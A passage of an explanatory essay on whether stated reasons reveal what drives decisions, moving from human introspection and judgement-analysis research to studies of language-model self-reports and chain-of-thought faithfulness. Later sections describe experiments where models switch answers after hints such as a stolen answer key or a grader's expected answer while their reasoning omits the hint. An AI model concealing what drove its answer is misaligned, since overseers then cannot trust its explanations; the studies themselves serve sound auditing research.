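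Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment failed this test. People usually looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose a shopper compared each pair with the one before it, and preferred the newer pair if it seemed no worse. Since all four pairs were identical, she would end up choosing the one on the far right. She would be right to say that she had chosen on quality and that position had not swayed her, because position only determined the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks say that a woman who rents the flat she saw on Thursday, after seeing others earlier in the week, has likewise not been unconsciously influenced by the day. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that sceptics have misunderstood what introspection could be expected to reveal in this case.

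This may be right, but nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so their rule is a conjecture. It would also do little to reassure an auditor, because even a faithful explanation can leave out the influence that matters most to the person who asked for it. A shop could have changed which pair people chose by laying them out in a different order, and an auditor could not have learned this from the shoppers' reasons.

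The critique is more damaging to the claim that people know no more about their own reasons than an onlooker does. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the test of awareness behind it, but they think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence, and that the way the mind is organised makes gaps between knowing and reporting likely. Shanks and Newell replied that researchers should not assume that decisions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. An auditor needs to find out whether the particular judgement she is examining is of a kind that people can report, and she can do that without settling this dispute.

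### Which expert judgements qualify

Asking for reasons is most likely to work for slow judgements made in steps. A mechanic who traces a fault by testing one part after another keeps each result in mind until he has decided what to test next, and can say what it was. Once people have practised a task enough, however, the intermediate results no longer pass through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon conclude that a novice may be able to report something that an expert cannot. The expert may no longer produce it in a form he could notice, so he hasn't necessarily forgotten it.

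A chick sexer's half-second glance fails the condition, but he could easily describe how he works the bead with his fingers when he is unsure about a bird. A radiologist may have nothing to report about her first impression of a mammogram, but she may be able to describe the checks she makes afterwards. An auditor will therefore tend to get better reasons for difficult cases than for easy ones, but shouldn't assume that the expert handles both in the same way.

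Some experts decide by recognising that a case resembles one they have seen before, rather than by applying a rule. If an auditor asks such an expert which factors he weighed, he will answer badly, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that his judgement was unconscious. Newell and Shanks make this point about laboratory tasks in which people learn to sort items but can't state the experimenter's rule. The participants may have been comparing the items with ones they remembered, so it would have been fairer to ask what each item reminded them of. A chick sexer who matches rare types to ones he remembers might also answer that question better.

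Experts can also give accurate reasons because their profession has taught them which factors should count. Nisbett and Wilson expect admissions officers and car mechanics to be fairly accurate for this reason. But these experts could have listed the same factors before they saw the case. An auditor who wants to learn more than the profession's rules should ask about cases in which the expert departed from them.

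Questions about a specific occasion also work better than general ones. Ericsson and Simon cite Flanagan, who asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time when they felt acutely disoriented and describe what they had seen, heard or felt. This asks people to remember instead of theorise, as do Klein's questions about particular fires. But memories fade, and Nisbett and Wilson expect people to fill the gaps with stock explanations, so it is better to ask about last night's fire than one from ten years ago.

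### When the question changes the judgement

Asking for reasons can also alter the judgement the auditor wants to understand. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment by Baranowski in which psychologists judged two series of clinical profiles. For the second series, some of them had to talk through their judgements, and the experimenter asked for more explanation whenever he thought a profile needed it. Compared with psychologists who worked in silence, they took two or three times as long, and a formula fitted to their judgements in one series was worse at predicting their judgements in the other. They had apparently begun to weigh the cues differently.

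Ericsson and Simon suggest that a skill that had worked mostly by recognition had turned into deliberate reasoning. If so, the psychologists in the experiment may have given quite a faithful account of a way of judging that they did not normally use. We can't tell from the experiment whether their judgements became better or worse.

Explaining doesn't always have this effect. In experiments by Brehmer, people predicted a number from the length of a line, and some of them had to describe the rule behind each prediction. This didn't affect their performance, probably because they already had to think about the numbers to make a prediction. The danger seems greatest when people have to put into words a judgement they normally make without them.

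In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that expert tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who rated the jams without giving reasons correlated .55 with the experts' ranking. Among students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only .11. Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had focused on qualities that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their preferences to match. The study had only 49 students, and disagreeing with expert tasters about jam is not necessarily a mistake.

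Face recognition is easier to check for accuracy. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a film of a bank robbery and had some of them describe the robber. Those people were then about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing. In 2014, a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment under a plan registered in advance and found that the effect was real but that its size depended heavily on timing. Describing the robber straight after the film reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, while describing him 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, reduced them by 16.

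An auditor can avoid some of this by having the expert commit to a judgement before anyone asks for reasons. This works better for the first case than for later ones, when the expert expects to be asked. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who know what they will have to report may change how they work so that they can report it. A nurse who must justify every alarm could start paying more attention to signs that look good in writing and less to a change in the baby that she can't quite describe.

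### What interviews recover from experts

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to turn experts' reasons into software. They built expert systems, which were programs that applied hundreds of if-then rules, and they got many of the rules by interviewing specialists. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the pioneers, called getting rules from specialists the bottleneck in building these systems. Specialists often gave rules that sounded sensible and then disagreed with what the program did when it followed them.

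In the early 1980s, Paul Johnson, a psychologist who studied experts, told a professor of medicine that the professor did not diagnose patients on the ward the way he taught in class. The professor replied that he knew this, but had no idea how he made diagnoses. He had to teach his students something, so he made up plausible methods and hoped the students would turn them into effective ones. Most experts who make up methods in this way are probably less aware that they are doing it.

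Interviewers responded with more structured methods, now known as cognitive task analysis. The interviewer goes through a particular task or incident with the expert and asks at each point what the expert noticed, decided and could have done instead. The interviews with the neonatal nurses broadly followed this approach.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) tried to measure how much an interviewer's questions add. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck, and compared what they said with a list of 46 steps. On average, the experts left out 71% of the clinical knowledge on the list, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. In a later interview, they described 44% of the steps without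 help and 66% with prompting.

The prompts helped, but a third of the steps were still missing. The sample was tiny, and the list covered only five decisions. The researchers had also drawn up the list from the same kind of interview with three other surgeons, so it could not include anything those surgeons were unable to put into words. The surgeons being tested might therefore have left out more than the study found. On the other hand, a teacher may skip a step because he thinks it is obvious, even if he could describe it when asked.

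These limits matter because people who promote the method tend to state its findings much more broadly. In *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a description of a training course, Yates, Feldon and Clark say that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. One figure is unlikely to hold for surgeons, firefighters and tax inspectors alike. Calculating it also requires a complete list of the decisions an expert makes, which an auditor doesn't have.

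The extra material seems useful. According to *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, teaching based on these interviews consistently works better than experts' own explanations. The reason was unclear from earlier studies, because professional designers had usually prepared the interview-based lessons. When the researchers separated the effects of content and design, the more specific content explained more of the advantage.

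What experts say can be useful without being an accurate account of what they do. The study of the surgeons counted the steps they mentioned but did not check whether they followed those steps when they operated. Ikomi and Guion, whose work Newell and Shanks describe, came closer to such a check. They used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of the 19, the policy the instructor stated predicted his judgements better than a statistical formula derived from his own past judgements. That is not far from an even split, but even a tie would be a respectable result for the interviews, because the formula was based on decisions the instructor had actually made.

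## Comparing stated reasons with the weights behind decisions

The formula that was compared with the flight instructors' own accounts came from judgement analysis. In this method, an analyst collects many of an expert's decisions and calculates how much each cue influenced them. An auditor can then compare the result with the expert's stated reasons. The method works even if the expert doesn't know how she decides, but it requires many decisions and a list of the cues that might matter.

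The method goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who thought people view the world through a lens of cues. A doctor, for example, can't see a disease directly, so she infers it from symptoms and test results. Kenneth Hammond and others developed this idea into a way of studying judgement. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2008) reviewed about five decades of this research, covering 249 task environments.

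### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer rates 100 invented applications from 0 to 100. Each application gives the applicant's income, savings and years in the current job. An analyst has made these three cues uncorrelated, because if high earners always had large savings too, he couldn't tell which of the two had affected her ratings.

He then standardises all the numbers. This means that he subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. An income of 1 is now one standard deviation above the average income, so he can compare the effect of income with the effect of years in a job. Finally, he looks for the three coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ that make this formula fit her ratings as closely as possible:

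rating = b₁ × income + b₂ × savings + b₃ × years in job + error

The error is the part of each rating that the cues don't account for, and multiple regression finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors. This gives the analyst the captured weights, which estimate how much each cue influenced the ratings. To get the officer's stated weights, he asks her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one counted for her.

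| Cue | Stated weight | Coefficient | Captured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Savings | 30 | 0.24 | 25% |
| Years in job | 20 | 0 | 0% |

He divides each coefficient by their sum, 0.96, to get the captured shares. The officer ranked the cues correctly, but she relied on income more than she thought, and years in the job had no detectable effect on her decisions. Chance is unlikely to explain the zero coefficient for years in the job. With 100 applications, each coefficient has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way. Even if the true coefficient were 0.13, the cue would have only about 12% of the total weight, less than the 20% she stated.

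The exact percentages are less reliable because they depend on the analyst's choice of measure. If the analyst had compared how much of the variation in the ratings each cue explains, which for uncorrelated cues is the square of its coefficient, income and savings would have split 90 to 10 instead of 75 to 25. The officer has little way of knowing which of these splits she is supposed to estimate when she assigns her points.

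The squares add up to about 0.58, so the formula explains about 58% of the variation in the ratings and leaves 42% unexplained. The officer might rate the same application differently next week. She may also be responding to something the analyst did not list, such as the applicant's address, or combining the cues in a way that a sum can't express, for instance by marking down everyone below a certain income.

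To find out, the analyst can slip the same applications in again later. If her two sets of ratings correlate at about .58, the formula already captures nearly everything stable in her judgement, and the rest is inconsistency. If they correlate at .95, she is consistently doing something the formula misses.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't prove that she adds up weighted cues in her head. She may match applications to ones she remembers, as chick sexers do with rare types, or apply simple rules one after another. Captured weights describe how her ratings depend on the cues, but they don't show how she reaches those ratings. A bank can still use them to spot the risk that a high income will make up for a lack of savings in her ratings.

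### How well people know their own weights

In 1971, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noted "serious discrepancies" between the weights judges stated and the weights captured from their decisions. Judges tended to overestimate how much they relied on minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on major ones, as the loan officer does. A year later, Slovic and colleagues published a study of 13 professional stockbrokers who judged stocks on eight cues. The brokers' stated and captured weights correlated at only .34. They also disagreed about what mattered, and each of the eight cues was the most important in at least one broker's opinion.

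This mismatch casts doubt on auditing experts by asking them, but Newell and Shanks think the questions may partly explain it. When an analyst asks a broker how important a company's earnings are, she may answer about share prices in general when he wanted to know about her own choices. She also states her weights only once, often after hundreds of judgements, so her answer is bound to be less reliable than the captured weights, which the analyst calculates from all those judgements.

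In *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992) and an earlier paper from 1989, Reilly and Doherty showed people a set of policies, each described by its weights, and asked them to pick out their own. People did this far better than earlier research had suggested they would, and in the 1989 paper Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". But when they compared the same people's stated and captured weights in the usual way, they found only poor to moderate agreement, as earlier studies had. People could recognise their policy better than they could state it.

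Some participants had an unfair advantage because they remembered particular numbers from when they had handed out their points, and could look for those to pick out their stated policy. In 2000, Harries and colleagues made this much harder in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*. They had 32 British family doctors make prescribing decisions, such as whether to give a cholesterol-lowering drug, for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 cues, including age and cholesterol level. The doctors also rated how important each cue was to them. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of captured policies, including her own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how she decided. She did the same with 12 charts of stated policies.

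Each doctor picked three charts, and one who guessed would have had a one in four chance of including her own. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time for captured policies and 50% for stated ones. If they had just remembered their earlier answers, they should have done clearly better on the stated policies, so they probably did know something about how they prescribe. They still missed their own chart about half the time, and we can't tell whether a colleague who had worked with a doctor for years would have picked her chart just as often.

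The stated weights were also incomplete. When Reilly and Doherty used both sets of weights to predict judgements they had set aside for testing, the captured weights did better in almost every case. The flight instructors' stated policies did better than the stated weights in Reilly and Doherty's studies. This may be because structured interviews drew more out of the instructors than dividing up points would have, or because the instructors were experts and Reilly and Doherty's participants were students.

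It helps to ask straight away, as Ericsson and Simon recommended. Lagnado and colleagues (2006) had people learn to make predictions from several cues, and after each prediction asked how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with captured weights calculated from short runs of neighbouring trials. The repeated questions did not affect the accuracy of people's predictions.

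Newer studies also allow for people who don't weigh the cues at all. Morris and colleagues asked people for their weights and their method of choosing in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants read descriptions of three common shortcuts and said whether they had used each one. The researchers then checked these answers against models fitted to the choices.

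### Why the weights may not match

In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) describes every test of self-insight as a comparison of two reconstructions. The analyst reconstructs the judge's policy from her decisions, and the judge reconstructs it when she describes how she decides. If the two reconstructions disagree, either could be wrong.

The loan officer may have poor insight and not know that years in the job don't affect her ratings. But she may also be inconsistent, weighing the cues one way in the morning and another way when she is tired. The regression then gives an average of her different weightings, and she has no single policy to report.

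The analyst may also have measured the wrong thing. Suppose the officer gave 20 points to "years in job" because she cares about steady work, and she counts someone who moves straight from one job to the next as steady. The analyst, however, counted only years in the current job. The officer would then be right that she pays attention to steady work, even though the coefficient for years in the current job is zero.

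Invented cases can also cause this kind of mismatch. Harries and colleagues imagined a doctor who uses excess weight and high blood pressure interchangeably because real patients tend to have both. If the analyst invents patients who have only one of the two, each cue will get only a moderate coefficient, even though the doctor truthfully calls both very important.

### What people say they want from AI responses

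In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show how much the result can depend on the measurements. They used PRISM, a public collection of conversations that people in many countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The 1,396 participants they studied first rated how important seven attributes of a response were to them, including being factual, helpful, creative and safe, and then held several conversations. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100.

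Chen and colleagues measured 12 properties of each answer's text and regressed the ratings on them. Length, which the survey had never mentioned, had the largest effect. An answer one standard deviation longer got about 5.6 more points, with everything else in the regression held equal. Relevance to the prompt was worth 3.7 points. Cautious phrases, which were meant to measure safety, made almost no difference, though participants had rated the importance of safety at about 80 out of 100 on average.

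The researchers then checked whether people who cared more about an attribute also rewarded the matching property of the text more. On average, they did not. This doesn't necessarily show poor insight, because the text measures were crude. For example, a program measured how factual and informative an answer was by counting numbers and capitalised words, but someone who values facts has no particular reason to prefer text with more capitalised words.

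So the researchers compared the same stated priorities with another measure, based on how factual, safe or creative other participants had found each model's answers. With this measure, people who prioritised an attribute did favour the models that were strong on it. Part of the improvement may have come from using averages over many people, which are less noisy than a word count.

People also tended to find longer answers more factual and informative. A participant who says she chose an answer because it was informative may therefore be describing her impression correctly without realising that length helped create it. Her reason would then leave out the effect of length, which a developer most needs to know about because a model can learn to pad its answers. The reasons people gave matched their impressions of an answer much better than its measured properties, but people reported their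 reasons and impressions together, after the conversation, so one may have influenced the other.

People's specific remarks about length predicted how much weight they gave it, but their rankings of the seven attributes did not. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. An auditor who wants to know about length should therefore ask about it specifically, but she can do so only if she thinks of it.

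The study also shows that the method needs many decisions from each person. Half the participants had no more than six conversations. When Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the average correlation between the two sets of estimates was only .02. The reasons people gave were much more consistent, with correlations between .55 and .76. But people can give the same mistaken explanation every time, so this consistency doesn't mean the reasons are more accurate.

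### Models that applied a rule and could not state it

Language models can make thousands of decisions without fatigue, and researchers can train them to follow a rule and then test whether they can report it. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) did this in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, using models available by June 2023. The models read strings of five words and labelled each string true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether it contained the word "lizard". The researchers also used trick cases, such as strings with a misspelt word, to check that the models had learned the intended rule and not a similar one.

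They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, until it applied ten such rules with more than 90% accuracy, including on trick cases. When they asked it to state the rules, it was wrong in all 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly. It did a little better when it only had to choose between two explanations, beating chance on about half of the rules even without the extra training.

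In another version of the test, the researchers put labelled examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models, and asked each model about the three kinds of rule it applied best. GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time, and the newer GPT-4 did so 72% of the time.

Neither result is strong evidence about self-knowledge. The labelled examples were in the prompt, so GPT-4 could have worked out the rule by reading them, as any outsider could. Sherburn and colleagues therefore call success on their test necessary but not sufficient for faithful explanation. GPT-3 was a base model, trained to continue text, with little practice at answering questions, so it may have been bad at putting any rule into words, its own or someone else's.

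Later researchers took the examples out of the prompt. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on either risky or cautious choices, and the models then correctly described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse without any clues in the conversation. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models trained to predict their own answers did so better than other models could. But a model could do this by computing its answer internally and reporting on it, which wouldn't require access to the reasons for that answer.

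### Weights chosen at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) applied judgement analysis to the reasons themselves. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for flats included floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute. To score an option, they multiplied each attribute by its weight and added the results, and the character chose the option with the higher score. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

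The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The examples showed the options and the choice, but not the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers estimated the weights behind them with logistic regression, a method for modelling either/or decisions. The estimated weights correlated at .84 and .87 with the random ones, so the training had largely worked.

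In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the captured weights at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. If both sets of weights followed bell curves around zero, a correlation of .54 would mean that a model reported the direction of a preference correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Reports with that accuracy are useful, but not reliable enough to depend on for a single decision.

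The models could not have worked out their weights by common sense, because the weights were random. They could not have looked back at their choices either, because they never made choices and reported weights in the same conversation. But fine-tuning had not completely replaced their original preferences, and common sense might have helped them guess what was left. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models the same questions before fine-tuning. The original models' answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only .10 and −.01. The original models serve the same purpose as the observers in the job applicant experiment.

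Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models further to report the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found for people is about .80, in the study by Morris and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the tasks were different and the models had been trained for the test.

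The training also helped with preferences that nobody had installed. The models made choices for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean picking a breakfast cereal, using only their general knowledge. Their stated weights correlated with their captured weights at .46 and .40 before they were trained to report, and at .71 and .70 afterwards. An auditor is mostly interested in preferences of this kind. But common sense might again explain the accurate reports, because another model with similar general knowledge could probably guess what the first one thinks Jean Valjean would like. To establish privileged access here, researchers would have to show that the model reports its own weights more accurately than another model can guess them.

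Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better or worse. The choices were also unusually well defined, with five attributes named in the question.

### Recalling a fact or observing a process

Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning may also have given their models a disposition to report the right weights, and they don't claim that the models introspected. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) credit the study with strong controls but likewise caution that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from monitoring what it is doing.

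People also report their preferences from memory. Someone who says she always takes the aisle seat is usually recalling a fact about herself, and could say it without remembering how she chose her seat this morning. Similarly, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might separately give the model a tendency to choose low ceilings and the information that Macbeth likes them. The two would match because the same training produced them.

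Stated reasons can mislead an audit when they differ from the weights behind the decisions. If a developer retrains a model and its choices change, the model might still report its old preference. It might also explain an unusual choice by its usual policy, as a loan officer who bases most decisions on income might cite income for a refusal she based on an address. Plunkett and colleagues measured general weights over many choices, so their correlations can't show that a model's explanation of any particular choice is accurate.

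An auditor would like a grounded report, meaning one caused by the same internal process that causes the decision. A correlation between reports and choices, however high, doesn't establish that the reports are grounded. Researchers would have to change the process and see whether the report changes with it, as a later study that builds on Plunkett's design has tried to do inside a model.

Singh and colleagues set an even higher standard for introspection, requiring a system to represent its own state as such. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain internal number passes a threshold. Its reports could be reliable, and the internal state would cause them, but the rule would not meet this standard. An auditor probably doesn't need a system to meet it, as long as the state being reported causes the report.

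Singh and colleagues' experiments are more directly useful to her. In earlier work by other researchers, language models had learned to predict labels calculated from their own activations, which seemed to require access to those activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict one set of these labels just as well from the input text alone. For another set, they scrambled the labels used in the calculation so that the models could no longer infer the answer from the text's meaning. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. Plunkett's random weights protect against this problem, but a study of ordinary, sensible preferences needs to compare self-reports with an outsider's predictions.

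### Cues that nobody has listed

Judgement analysis can give weights only to the cues on the analyst's list. Plunkett and colleagues had a complete list because they had made up the policies themselves, but nobody has such a list for a radiologist.

An analyst who studied chick sexers without knowing about round and pointy beads might record each chick's weight, down colour and bead size. Since males usually have larger beads, he would attribute some of the effect of shape to size, and might conclude that sexers go by size. If the sexers were consistent but his measurements left much of the variation in their decisions unexplained, he could infer that he had missed something, but not what it was.

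Experts can help list the factors to test, even if they are poor judges of how much each one counts. For instance, an analyst could have recorded the signs that the neonatal nurses named and tested their influence. Chen and colleagues included length because earlier research had found that raters tend to favour long answers. But asking the shoppers in the stocking experiment would not have put position on the list.

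## Changing a cue to see whether the decision follows

Even after listing every cue, an analyst can't tell which of two an expert uses if the two nearly always agree. A male chick's bead is usually both rounder and larger than a female's, so the analyst needs a large flat bead or a small round one to find out whether a chick sexer relies on shape or size.

### Two cues that nearly always agree

Suppose a sexer says he calls a chick male if its bead is large, but without realising it he goes only by the bead's shape. An auditor watches him sort 100 chicks, and size and shape indicate the same sex in 95 of them. His stated reason therefore fits 95 of his decisions. The auditor may dismiss the other five as slips, because the decisions of a sexer who really went by size but slipped on one chick in 20 would match that reason equally often.

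She then draws 40 beads, 20 large and flat and 20 small and round. The sexer calls all the large flat ones female and all the small round ones male, so his stated reason fits none of these decisions. If he had gone by size and made a mistake one time in 20, his reason would have fit about 38 of the 40.

The auditor could also wait for birds in which the cues disagree. At a rate of five in every 100, she would need about 800 chicks to see 40 such birds, which is less than an hour's work for a sexer. But a doctor who makes ten diagnoses of a certain kind each week would take a year and a half to reach 800. Captured weights depend on the same few exceptions. Birds with a large flat bead may also be unusual in other ways, whereas in a drawing the auditor can change only the bead's shape.

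If the stated reason had fitted the sexer's decisions on 20 of the 40 drawings, the result would have been harder to interpret. He might have been combining both cues, or he might have been guessing because the drawings left out something he normally uses.

Sometimes such a test happens by accident. Gary Allport of BirdLife International told Horsey about some bird-watchers who didn't recognise the jizz of a distant wader, which turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. Word spread and a crowd gathered, but the bird was too far away for anyone to identify it until it landed near the hide.

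If asked beforehand how they recognised that species, the bird-watchers would probably have said they knew its overall look. The accident suggests that this look depended on the tail, or at least on proportions that change without it. It doesn't show whether they used the tail as a separate cue or saw the bird as a whole, since losing a part also alters the whole. If they had seen only intact birds, they might never have learned that the tail or those proportions mattered.

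### Adding a cue to a question

Language models suit this kind of test because a researcher can ask the same question with and without a cue in separate conversations. Most of the experiments examine a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, have had extra training that makes them write long chains of thought. A loan officer explains her decision afterwards, but a model writes its chain of thought first and continues from it to the answer, so one might expect the chain of thought to be faithful.

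Many researchers rely on a model's chain of thought to show what the model computed. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the main claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

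*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a version of the usual test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, records its answer, and then asks again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher counts the cue as having influenced it. Another model then reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the cue. If 200 answers switch and the chain of thought acknowledges the cue in 140 of them, the disclosure rate is 70%.

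Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one experiment, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order. The shoppers in the stocking experiment also did not mention position.

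In 2025, Anthropic tested two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, with six kinds of cue. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young notes that the chains of thought that left out the cue were longer than those that acknowledged it, so an auditor can't treat a longer explanation as a more open one. When further training led models to exploit the cues more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

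Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with published weights. Across 10,276 switched answers, the disclosure rate was 69.7%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Young scored the answers in two ways. In one, a single model judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. In the other, a search for phrases such as "the professor said" settled the clear cases, and a panel of three models judged the rest.

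| Cue that points to a wrong answer | Disclosure, single judge | Disclosure, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question label it as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

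The two methods' results differ most when the cue is the professor. A model's response can easily mention him and then present the answer as worked out independently. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a judge who checks whether the reasoning relied on him may not.

DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% with Young's single judge, against 39% in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit and the judge more lenient, and that the model may have changed. An auditor can therefore learn little from a disclosure rate unless she knows how the researchers worded the cue and what they counted as acknowledging it.

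The test can also overestimate the cue's influence. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any small change to the question, and sometimes it will choose the cued option by chance. In those cases the cue had no influence, and the model had nothing to disclose. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a cue.

What an auditor finds also depends on which part of the output they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a search for key words in 10,506 switched answers. In 55.4% of cases, words related to the cue appeared in the chain of thought but not in the final answer. They appeared in both places in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. Young found a similar gap and suggests that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the cue may also be missing because the final answer omits most of the working,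 and a search for key words can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

### Cues that arrive indirectly

A professor's opinion in the middle of an exam question is an obvious cue. When models carry out tasks, they often pick up cues less directly, from emails or files they open. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with cues about the user's own preferences. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Either a plain summary stated the user's politics, or the model had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. This information appeared in either the user's message or the output of a software tool.

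The researchers counted a chain of thought as disclosing the influence only if it stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference, so a mention alone was not enough. All 15 models disclosed the influence less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, with differences of 8 to 77 percentage points. They also disclosed it less often when they had to infer the preference. The difference remained when the researchers compared cues that models had rated as equally clear, so the difficulty of understanding the raw material does not fully explain it.

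Asking the models for more openness did not reliably help. The researchers told them to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. They then compared how often the models followed cues from each of the two sources without disclosing it. The gap between the sources narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without disclosing it.

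Chance agreement is a problem for these results too. Gema and colleagues ran each scenario with two opposite preferences, so a model that always favoured the same option, whatever the cue, would still match the cue half the time. Across the four conditions, answers matched the cue in 43% to 58% of cases. The researchers reduced the problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but some matching answers may still have been unrelated to the cue.

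### Why an omission is clearer evidence than a mention

Suppose a model reliably answers C when the question mentions the professor and B when it doesn't, and its chain of thought never refers to him. Then the cue affects the answer, and the chain of thought leaves it out. An auditor can conclude this without knowing anything about the model's internals.

A mention of the cue proves much less, because the cue is in the prompt and the model may repeat it whether or not it affects the answer. A model that listed every detail of every question would get a perfect disclosure rate without revealing which details affected its answers.

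Researchers can learn more from mentions of a cue if they also look at cases where the cue did not change the answer. If a model mentions the professor in 70% of the cases where it switches its answer and in 10% of those where it doesn't, the mentions help show when he influenced it. If it mentions him in 70% of both, the mentions don't help at all.

Whether a model acknowledges a cue may also depend on the kind of cue. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that acknowledges a cue may still follow it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that adding misleading text can lead them to acknowledge cues more often and also to make more of the errors that the cues point to.

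Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission may show only that an explanation is incomplete, since any short account in words must leave out most of what a network computes. In experiments on three fairly small models, they took chains of thought that did not mention a cue and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it omitted the cue.

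The models also answered the same questions many times. Google's Gemma 3 4B had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For cues hidden in tags or marked with black squares, further attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue does not make the rest of an explanation false. The professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an argument for C that it would otherwise have missed, and the model might then report that argument accurately. But the figure for 16 attempts is less reassuring than it looks, because a model with a 13% chance of mentioning the professor each time would have an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts. An auditor usually gets one explanation, which is too incomplete for her purpose if it leaves out the cue that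 decided the answer.

### Applications that differ in one detail

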